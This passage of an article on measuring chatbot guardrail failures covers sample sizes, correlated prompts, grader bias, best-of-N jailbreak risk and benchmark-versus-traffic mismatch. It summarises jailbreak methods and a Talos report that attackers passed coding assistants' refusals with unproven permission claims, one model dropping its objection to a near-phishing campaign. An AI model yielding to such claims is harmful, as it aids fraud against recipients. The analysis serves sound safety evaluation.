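| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe start out even, a clean result has to cut those odds a hundredfold to justify release. Many testers can manage a battery of 915 prompts, but few could write and grade 92,097. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds of any failure rate below about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm is that rare, because nobody has good measurements.

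Kaur, who works at a security company's laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, assumes the failure rates instead of measuring them. Published estimates are sparse, so the conclusion that current public batteries are large enough for common harms depends on how common those harms actually are. This matters less for the table, because the pharmacy can look up the rate it would refuse to accept.

One failure is sometimes stronger evidence than zero failures. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure moves even odds to 1.54 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, while zero failures would move them less far towards the lower rate. If the lower rate is always half the higher, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.133%, and zero failures is the stronger evidence above that.

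A failure that the tester can reproduce proves that the system can give the disallowed reply, and no number of clean results can disprove that. If the reply is dangerous enough, that may be all the tester needs to know. But a single failure isn't always evidence of a higher failure rate. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, a tester would expect 5.2 or 2.6 failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure favours the lower rate, as a clean result would. When one rate is twice the other, a single failure in 520 prompts favours the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%.

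### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two systems takes more prompts than putting a limit on one system's failure rate. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Kaur calculates that if one system fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a battery the size of AdvBench has a power of only 22.6%. A power of 80% takes about 3,679 prompts for each system.

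That calculation treats the two systems' outcomes as unrelated. When both get the same prompts, they often fail on the same ones, and a paired comparison removes some of the noise. Miller gives the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it is likely to be off by chance, as

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub> × correlation).

If the correlation between the systems' outcomes were 0.5, about 2,000 shared prompts would be enough, which is still four times the size of AdvBench.

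### Variants that fail together

These sample sizes assume independent prompts, but variants of one seed request tend to pass or fail together. The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants per seed and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a battery has 500 disguised requests, made by writing 25 variants of each of 20 seeds. If the correlation between results for variants of the same seed (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the 500 items give as much information as about 147 independent ones, or 29% of the nominal sample. If ρ were 1, all 25 variants of a seed would pass or fail together, and the battery would give only as much information as 20 independent items.

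If all 500 pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.6% for 500 independent items and about 2% for 147. Kaur cautions that the design effect is only an approximation here and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. That model gives a bound of about 1.2% for this battery. A run with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the pharmacy has to take the value from an earlier battery or choose a cautious one.

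The effect can be large. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large. Batteries that translate the same requests into several languages have the same structure. The remedies are decades old, including every method implemented in *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing model tests.

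### Failures per prompt and failures per reply

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful replies on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. However, Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful reply was enough to count a prompt, the number of harmful replies could have been from 4 to 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all replies.

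The failure rate per reply is the relevant one for someone who asks once. The rate per prompt is closer to the risk from someone who can ask five times. A report that gives only the count of failed prompts, "4 of 328", lets readers assess the risk from repeated attempts but not from a single one.

Extra replies to each prompt can't replace extra prompts, because some of the variance of the average score comes from the choice of prompts. In a worked example by Miller with evenly spread question difficulty, taking two replies per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of extra replies could cut it by more than two thirds.

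### When a high attack success rate is weak evidence

An attack that succeeds against nearly every system is weak evidence about any one of them. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates for adaptive red-teaming campaigns. One campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A success multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, and a failure divides them by 9.

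Suppose a second campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it often obtains replies that violate the policy but help nobody. A success then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by only 0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06. Both campaigns have a 90% success rate against unsafe systems, so a report that gave only that figure would hide the difference between them.

The tester can learn the two rates only from systems whose status is already known. One such system is a positive control, a model that can definitely produce the forbidden material. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

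Each campaign also counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, because each message is based on the last reply and so isn't an independent test. A second trial has to start again from the beginning, preferably with a different person who knows nothing about the first attempt.

### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates should be compared only if they are meant to measure the same thing and the prompts and grader measure it accurately. Published jailbreak studies make invalid comparisons, similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

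Their main example is a study that credited an attack called Generation Exploitation with an 89% success rate and a rival, GCG, with 31%. GCG adds a string of characters to the request, and the study sampled one reply per request. Generation Exploitation varies the model's sampling settings, and the study sampled 392 replies, then used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

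1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time. The extra attempts could therefore account for the whole advantage.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 replies at each setting. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. The added randomness gave many requests that had almost no chance of succeeding a small one, and repeated attempts made at least one success more likely. In another experiment, asking the unmodified question 50 times at high temperature succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new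 jailbreak should at least do better than repeating the unmodified question.

The prompts can also be invalid. That earlier study's 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team found that, of the study's ten prompts on political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A system that answers a harmless prompt is still scored as unsafe.

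A grader that is equally accurate on two systems can still create a false difference between them if its mix of errors differs. Suppose both systems give disallowed replies half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. On one system, it catches 76% of disallowed replies and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable ones, so it reports a failure rate of 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports a rate of 60%.

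Changing the grader can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when the grader only checked for refusal phrases. When a language model graded the replies for useful detail, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. Nobody had validated the language-model grader for this use, so 2.7% may not be exact, but the back-translations show that 96.0% is far too high.

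### Repeated attempts

In Nguyen's main test, Llama 2-7B gave no successful reply to any of the 50 unmodified requests. When the team sent each request 100 times at the software's default temperature, half of the requests got at least one successful reply, as judged by the language-model grader. One author read the replies informally and put the share at about 42%.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> would predict such results well if every request had the same chance of success, but some requests are much easier than others. If 100 requests each have a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 attempts each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but only one request will ever succeed.

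A tester could instead estimate p separately for each request, but this tends to underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker. A request that succeeds 0.2% of the time has an 82% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, in which case the tester would estimate p as zero. Over 1,000 attempts, the same request has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how the chances vary between requests. If S is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, they predict the share for a larger number N as

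1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)<sup>α</sup>,

where α comes from the fitted curve. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 84%.

Feng's team tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. When it used 100 attempts to predict the results of 1,000, its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the request-by-request method. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters was less successful than a trained attack program on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

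Both methods assume that attempts are independent. They therefore understate the risk from an attacker who learns from refusals and overstate the risk from one whose account is suspended after 20 attempts.

Failures also accumulate when many people each ask a different question once. If the questions have failure chances p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>). Often, a few questions with high failure chances account for most of that chance, and a small battery may contain none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the highest failure chance in a larger set of questions by measuring each test question's chance of producing the harmful output and extending the trend in the ten highest.

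In one study, forecasts of the risk among 90,000 questions, based on a test of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. That margin is wide, so a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but finding no failures in 900 questions would, by itself, give no forecast. The method works only if the larger set contains the same kind of questions as the test.

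### What a report has to state

Published results often omit the figures needed for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. None of the documents described how closely the outcomes were related. Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks and found that scores typically come without confidence intervals. They recommend calling such a score an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", which readers could easily apply to prompts the test did not cover.

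Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each category of harm. A shorter version for the pharmacy's 500 disguised requests, with an added line on repeated attempts, might look like this:

| What to state | Pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of prompt | Disguised requests for prescription drugs, in English |
| Procedure | Fixed prompts, sent through the website with all guardrails on |
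| What counts as a failure | A practical way to get the drug without a prescription, as judged by two pharmacists |
| Unit of analysis | One prompt, with one reply |
| Failures and trials | 0 of 500 |
| Related items | 20 seeds with 25 variants each; correlation of 0.1, taken from an earlier battery |
| 95% upper bound | 0.6% if the items are independent; 1.2% after allowing for families |
| Positive control | The same prompts obtained disallowed replies from an unguarded model in 430 of 500 cases |
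| Repeated attempts | Not tested |
| Rate to rule out, chosen before the run | 1% |

The positive control shows that the prompts can cause failures, so the clean result isn't just due to weak prompts. The pharmacy wanted to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but after allowing for the families, it can rule out only rates above 1.2%. Adding variants of the same 20 seeds would help little, so the tester should write new seeds.

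## How battery prompts differ from what people send

A battery's failure count applies to prompts written like its items. To apply it to customers, the pharmacy would have to know how closely those items resemble customers' messages, and the resemblance depends on the sender. Ordinary users ask for things the policy allows. Some people ask plainly for something disallowed, perhaps without knowing it. Deliberate attackers disguise a request or keep trying after a refusal. In the pharmacy's imagined month, these three groups send 999,000, 900 and 100 messages respectively.

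The groups overlap, because a customer who openly asks for opioids and is refused may claim to be a doctor a minute later. They still need to be considered separately because researchers have millions of messages from ordinary users, far fewer plain requests for disallowed things, and very few records of serious attackers.

### Ordinary users in public collections

Companies keep most conversations private, so outside researchers rely on a few public collections. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish users' conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare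 two side by side.

Real messages are messier than battery items. MLCommons' first prompts were mostly single, correctly spelled sentences, each about one hazard. Zhao and colleagues' examples from WildChat include requests too vague to answer without a follow-up, messages that switch language halfway, and a conversation that goes from a question about depression to a request for website code. About 41% of WildChat conversations had more than one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten. Benign controls aren't typical of ordinary messages either, because testers choose them to resemble harmful requests.

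Each collection also draws a particular kind of user. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and was shared on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect people in IT and members of those Reddit communities to be overrepresented. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid under their own name. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62% were requests for help with writing, including fiction. A pharmacy that used these messages to measure false alarms would be testing its filter largely on requests its customers don't send.

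The comparison website also required no account, and its operators kept visitors interested by publishing rankings of the models. Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of the questions by topic and found that most were about coding and software. Some groups of prompts were so alike that scripts may have submitted them in bulk, and the team warns that the topics might not reflect real-world use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analysed 777,453 of the English conversations, describes them as evaluation sessions in which users tend to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on. Comparing a battery with this collection therefore partly compares professional test prompts with amateur ones.

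The companies' own studies cover more typical traffic, although outsiders can't inspect the conversations. In OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT accounts, about 4% of messages were about computer programming, compared with over a third of Claude conversations in Anthropic's reports from the same year. If two general-purpose chatbots differ this much, neither is a good guide to what people ask a pharmacy. Testers can still learn from the public collections how people phrase things and copy that phrasing into new items, but the collections don't show the pharmacy's mix of requests.

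### People who ask plainly

Estimates of how often people ask for disallowed things vary widely. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier, a free filter for harmful text, on user messages from several collections. It flagged 6.05% of messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a set of conversations users chose to share. Since the classifier was the same, the nearly fortyfold range reflects who used each service and what they were willing to make public.

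The share of messages counted as toxic also depends on the classifier. When Zhao and colleagues added a second one, the share of WildChat messages flagged by at least one of them rose to 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The team read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. Each classifier therefore missed many toxic messages, and the true share could exceed 10.46%.

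A product may also allow messages that a classifier flags as toxic. About 89% of the WildChat user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual, and some products permit adult fiction. The classifier flagged sexual content more than a hundred times as often as self-harm, whereas AILuminate has the same number of prompts for each of its twelve hazards. Equal numbers let a tester examine rare hazards as closely as common ones, but an average over all twelve doesn't describe any real group of users.

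Human labels show more clearly how often people disguise toxic requests. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They classed 7.10% as toxic, including the 1.75% that were jailbreak attempts, so about three-quarters of the toxic messages contained no jailbreak attempt. To save labour, the team used an automatic filter to label the messages it scored as least toxic. In a trial, this method had missed one toxic message in 48.

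The makeup of this sample affects the three-to-one ratio. It contains only opening messages, so it leaves out jailbreaks that people tried after a refusal. It is also more than 99% English, because Lin and colleagues removed the few messages in other languages. A demonstration of a new chatbot probably drew many curious people, so some of the jailbreaks may have come from people who didn't intend to use the answer.

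People may also take disallowed requests to the model most likely to fulfil them. Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations in which the moderation classifier flagged at least one user message. The shares for six of the models on their website were:

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% |
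| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% |

Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-13B-chat had about the same number of conversations, but Vicuna had more than eight times as many with a flagged user message. Vicuna was also far more compliant. The classifier flagged its replies in 6,721 conversations, compared with 53 for Llama-2. Visitors who wanted explicit material may have learned which model would write it, or a few people may have sent the same prompts many times, since the counts include repeats.

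If visitors did choose their model this way, guardrails affect which requests arrive as well as how the model replies. An assistant with a reputation for supplying opioids would attract more requests for them. The pharmacy could measure its mix of requests accurately in March, loosen its filter in April and find by June that the mix had changed.

### How far test prompts are from real queries

Kaur compared the text of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using two measures of similarity. One is based on shared words, with rare words given more weight, and the other is based on meaning. On either measure, identical prompts would score 1 and prompts with nothing in common would score about 0.

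The test prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055. On both measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to what people typed on the website.

Part of this gap is unavoidable, because prompts on any narrow subject resemble each other more than they resemble a broad collection. A thousand real questions about gardening would show the same pattern. The measurements are therefore good evidence that the batteries cover a small part of what people send, but they don't show that the prompts are unnatural.

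Running both AdvBench and HarmBench gives a tester two narrow samples of hostile prompts but no sample of ordinary traffic. On two further measures of distance, the batteries were about as far from each other as they were from the real queries.

Kaur warns that the result applies only to ordinary use, because the website's queries don't represent the disallowed requests and deliberate attacks that a product also receives. A battery could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. To check, researchers would need a large public collection of real attack messages. Kaur knows of none and would prioritize building one over enlarging the existing batteries.

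A tester can't infer a limit on the failure rate among users from a clean result without assuming some link between the battery's items and users' messages. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant mishandles every request in which the customer misspells the drug's name, and no item in the battery contains a misspelling. The assistant could pass all 500 disguised requests and still fail on a third of the real ones, if a third of those customers misspell "oxycodone". Adding another 5,000 correctly spelled items wouldn't reveal the problem.

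### Loaded words and near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench poorly represent real attacks as well as ordinary use. They listed the most frequent words and phrases in the two sets and found many that make a harmful purpose obvious, such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". A fraudster who wants help has little reason to mention fraud or a wish to avoid arrest. Golchin and Wetter suspect that such phrases serve mainly to trigger a model's safeguards.

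Models that had refused nearly all the original requests complied with most of them once neutral wording replaced the loaded phrases. The pharmacy's two-by-two grid was designed to find this kind of effect. Some of the change may be reasonable, as with the grid, if the neutral versions are vaguer or milder than the originals.

The repetition is easier to verify. Golchin and Wetter compared every prompt in AdvBench with every other and found that over 45% had a near-identical partner, using a similarity threshold of 0.95. More than 11% still had one at 0.99, which means almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much better, with 16% duplicates at that threshold, although the matching sample of mathematics problems had only 3.5%. (Kaur's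 average of 0.18 is compatible with these figures, because most pairs in a set are unrelated even if nearly every prompt has a close twin.)

Near-duplicate prompts weaken a zero-failure result in the same way as variants of one seed. If AdvBench's 520 prompts are independent, zero failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. However, at least 234 of the prompts have a near-identical partner. If near-identical prompts always pass or fail together, those 234 contain at most 117 distinct requests. Adding the other 286 prompts gives at most 403, which raises the bound to at least 0.74%. The bound would be higher still if the duplicates come in groups of three or four.

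### How a filter learns a dataset's style

A filter can also come to rely on the peculiar style of test prompts. A developer trains it on labelled examples, often from several public datasets, then tests it on new ones. If these come from the same datasets, the filter may do well just by recognising which dataset each example came from.

Suppose a vendor trains a filter on harmful examples from AdvBench, which are curt commands, and harmless examples from office emails, which open with a greeting and end with a signature. The filter could learn to detect greetings instead of harm, because greetings separate the two groups almost as well. It could still score nearly 100% on new AdvBench commands and office emails. But at a pharmacy, it might pass a polite email asking for opioids without a prescription and block a customer who types "tell me how to return tablets".

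Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this kind of testing overstates a filter's performance. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts and trained filters on the activations of several open models. The measure was AUC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

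With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. When Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs that the filter ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For the other three models in the main comparison, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

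Filters also did worse on harmless text that was unlike their training data. One of the datasets consists of emails from Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. A filter trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, while a filter trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4%. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. No vendor has trained a filter on the pharmacy's messages, so the higher figure is more relevant to the pharmacy.

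Fomin then trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features extracted from the model's activations, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations used for the AUC figures above. Always choosing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so for those 11 the source determines the label.

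Fomin doesn't claim that filters fail on new datasets because they rely on style. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only about 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. The gap also remained among datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, where recognising the source is less helpful. Seven standard remedies failed to close it. A new dataset can also be harder. When each dataset was left out in turn, the Llama filter caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench.

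ToxicChat gives similar evidence from real conversations. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on six earlier collections of toxic text combined, many of them from social media. It detected 37.2% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat and 5.1% of the jailbreaks. When they trained the same model on other ToxicChat messages instead, it detected 68.7% of the toxic messages and 83.5% of the jailbreaks. The second version may have partly learned patterns specific to Vicuna's early users, so it could do worse on other people's messages.

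When the pharmacy buys a filter, it should ask the vendor for results on datasets not used in training, then test the filter on its own customers' messages. A vendor who reports 99% accuracy on "unseen" prompts may only mean that those exact sentences were not in the training data.

### What attackers left behind

The best public evidence on serious attackers comes from data they leaked by mistake. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, described a collection of prompt histories from AI coding tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed these files online, and that the tools included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

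The researchers found that most of the time, someone told the model they had permission, and it complied. Common claims were that the person owned the equipment or was taking part in a hacking competition. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks, though some attackers spread a risky job over several sessions so that no single request looked alarming.

In one case, an operator planned to send "account update" emails to tens of millions of people. The model objected that many recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan close to phishing. The operator replied, without offering proof, that the addresses belonged to former users, and the model withdrew its objection. In another case, a model supplied a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic, then kept resisting further work on it.

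Other refusals held. One model refused to run an attack program against a live website without written authorisation. Another operator met so much resistance that they switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. Deciding what to refuse is difficult because security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models have to support people who research vulnerabilities for a living.

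Golchin and Wetter, citing earlier research on deception and on evading classifiers, describe real attacks as well crafted, unlike everyday prompts and driven by a hidden purpose. These logs fit only part of that description. A false claim of permission does hide the purpose, and one well-organised group in the logs chose neutral wording to avoid refusals. But most of the attackers took little care, and one gave an AI agent the persona of a "black-hat pentester", meaning a criminal who breaks into computer systems.

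The two accounts may describe different people. Attackers who leave their prompt histories open to the internet are probably less careful than average. Talos also had to recognise the activity as malicious, which favours blatant cases. For some of the bug-hunting work, it couldn't tell whether the person had a client's permission or was falsely claiming it to persuade the model. The logs come from coding tools, so they are also weak evidence about people who try to get drugs from a pharmacy's chatbot.

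The logs show that simple claims worked for several attackers on more than one platform, but Talos gives no total number of conversations or overall success rate, so we can't tell how often such claims fail. Someone who gave up after a refusal would have left a short, unremarkable log, if any.

Real attacks can be long. One operator's assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two sessions. A battery of single messages tests only the opening of such a session, and even a scripted ten-turn conversation covers a small part of it.

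Less serious attackers often copy their prompts from others. Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were copied word for word from prompts that circulated online, and the seven most common appeared 9,845 times in total. One of them, written to obtain sexual stories, appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. If a reply flagged by either classifier counts as a success, the success rates of the seven ranged from 16% to 71%. A battery of well-known jailbreaks may be quite realistic for these users, at least until new prompts become popular.

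To reflect both kinds of evidence, the pharmacy's battery needs copied jailbreaks as well as short, unverifiable claims, such as "I'm the pharmacist on duty", without a theatrical story around them. AILuminate's knowledgeable persona, who might claim to be a safety researcher, is closer to what Talos found than the elaborate role-play that fills many jailbreak collections.

### The dispute over contrived tests

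Developers sometimes dismiss an outside test by saying that ordinary people would never behave like the tester. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's AI companions would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and the scenario hypothetical, but it still added safeguards.

Testers argue that a stress test need not reflect typical use. Engineers load a bridge beyond its normal traffic to learn how much it can bear. Once a tester finds a fault, the company also has good reason to fix it before a customer finds it, even if the tester needed hours, because someone with a strong motive may search for just as long.

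A disallowed reply obtained by testing the live product shows that the failure can happen, but not that many users get such replies. A newspaper that wrote "the chatbot does this to children" based on a few long test conversations would need evidence about how children use it. A company that replied "this hardly ever happens" would also need evidence, and only the company has the records. Estimating the error rate among users requires knowing how often they send each kind of prompt, as well as the battery's results.

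Contrived prompts can mislead in either direction. Meta's complaint implies that they make a product look more dangerous than it is. Golchin and Wetter call AdvBench and HarmBench contrived for the opposite reason, because openly criminal wording is easy to refuse and makes models look safer. In a single battery, disguised prompts may overstate how often the pharmacy's customers get disallowed replies, while openly worded ones may overstate how well the filter would catch a plain request in everyday language.

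Some people who build safety benchmarks have doubts about them. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of these people between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry said they judged deployed products through red teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a public-relations campaign. Another feared the benchmarks could give developers a "false sense" of safety.

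Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common these views are. Their scepticism still deserves some weight, because benchmark developers have more reason to exaggerate the value of their work than to play it down. It also agrees with Yu and colleagues' review, which found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks tested only known risks with predetermined triggers. User logs, by contrast, can contain problems that nobody thought to write a prompt for.

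Real messages also change after a battery is written. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. A pharmacy battery written before these drugs became popular would have no items about them, even if it closely matched the messages of the time. Yet four of the five developers had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to cost and a lack of incentives. One developer had meant to maintain a benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another said updates would require new data, which were hard to get. The pharmacy can get new data more easily, because its customers send it a million new messages every month.

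## From a battery score to an error rate among users

The pharmacy can estimate how common each kind of message is by reading and sorting a random sample of the messages it receives each month. Its battery measures how often the guardrails mishandle each kind. Combining the two gives an error rate for customers, which can differ greatly from the battery's overall score.

### One set of error rates, two mixes

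Let f<sub>k</sub> be the error rate for messages of kind k. For a harmless kind, an error is a false alarm. For a disallowed kind, it is a miss, meaning a request that gets a disallowed reply. If kind k makes up a share q<sub>k</sub> of the battery, the battery's error rate is

Σ q<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>,

where Σ means adding up over all kinds. If the same kind makes up a share p<sub>k</sub> of traffic, the error rate among users is

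Σ p<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub>.

The error rates are the same in both sums. Only the shares differ, because the tester chooses q<sub>k</sub> and the customers determine p<sub>k</sub>.

Suppose the pharmacy's battery has 100 items of each of its four kinds. The table shows the errors to expect in the battery and in a month of traffic:

| Kind of message | Error rate | Errors per 100 items | Messages a month | Errors a month | Blocked a month |
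|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.2 | 989,000 | 1,978 | 1,978 |
| Sensitive but legitimate | 10% | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Plainly disallowed | 5% | 5 | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Disallowed and disguised | 40% | 40 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | | 55.2 (of 400) | 1,000,000 | 3,063 | 3,893 |

The error rate is 55.2 / 400 = 13.8% in the battery and 3,063 / 1,000,000, or about 0.31%, in traffic. The battery's rate is 45 times the rate in traffic, although the guardrails have the same error rate on each kind of message in both.

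The mix of harmful and harmless messages also affects how often a block is correct. In the battery, the guardrails block 155 harmful items and about 10 harmless ones, so about 94% of blocks are correct. In customer traffic, only 915 of the 3,893 blocked messages are harmful, or about 24%. Customers send 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more wrong blocks than right ones. If the pharmacy suspended customers after a single block, about three-quarters of the suspensions would be mistakes.

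Disguised requests make up a tenth of the harmful messages but nearly half of the 85 misses, so an engineer who wants to reduce misses should look at them first. Ordinary questions account for almost two-thirds of all errors and are the place to start if the goal is to reduce the total.

The total error rate is a bad target by itself, because it counts a blocked question about a delivery the same as an answered request for opioids. If the pharmacy switched off every guardrail and all 1,000 disallowed requests succeeded, the total error rate would fall from 0.31% to 0.10%. The guardrails prevent 915 misses but cause 2,978 false alarms, so they are worth having if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Most pharmacists would presumably put the ratio far higher, but the pharmacy still has to choose one, and that choice isn't visible in a single error rate.

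### Reweighting and its conditions

To turn the battery's score into an estimate for traffic, the tester weights each item by p<sub>k</sub> / q<sub>k</sub>. Pollsters do the same when they have interviewed too many people from one age group. Each ordinary item in the pharmacy's battery gets a weight of 0.989 / 0.25, or about 4, and each disguised item gets 0.0001 / 0.25 = 0.0004. One false alarm on an ordinary item therefore raises the estimate as much as 9,890 misses on disguised items.

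For this to work, the tester has to know each kind's share of messages, which is easy to estimate from a sample for common kinds but not for rare ones. A random sample of 10,000 messages might contain one disguised request, which would be compatible with a true number anywhere from about 3 to 560 a month. This uncertainty affects the estimate of misses much more than the total error rate. If the true number were 1,000 instead of 100, misses would rise from 85 to 445, but the total error rate would rise only from 0.31% to 0.34%. Counting disguised requests with the filter itself would be worse than sampling, because the filter misses many of them.

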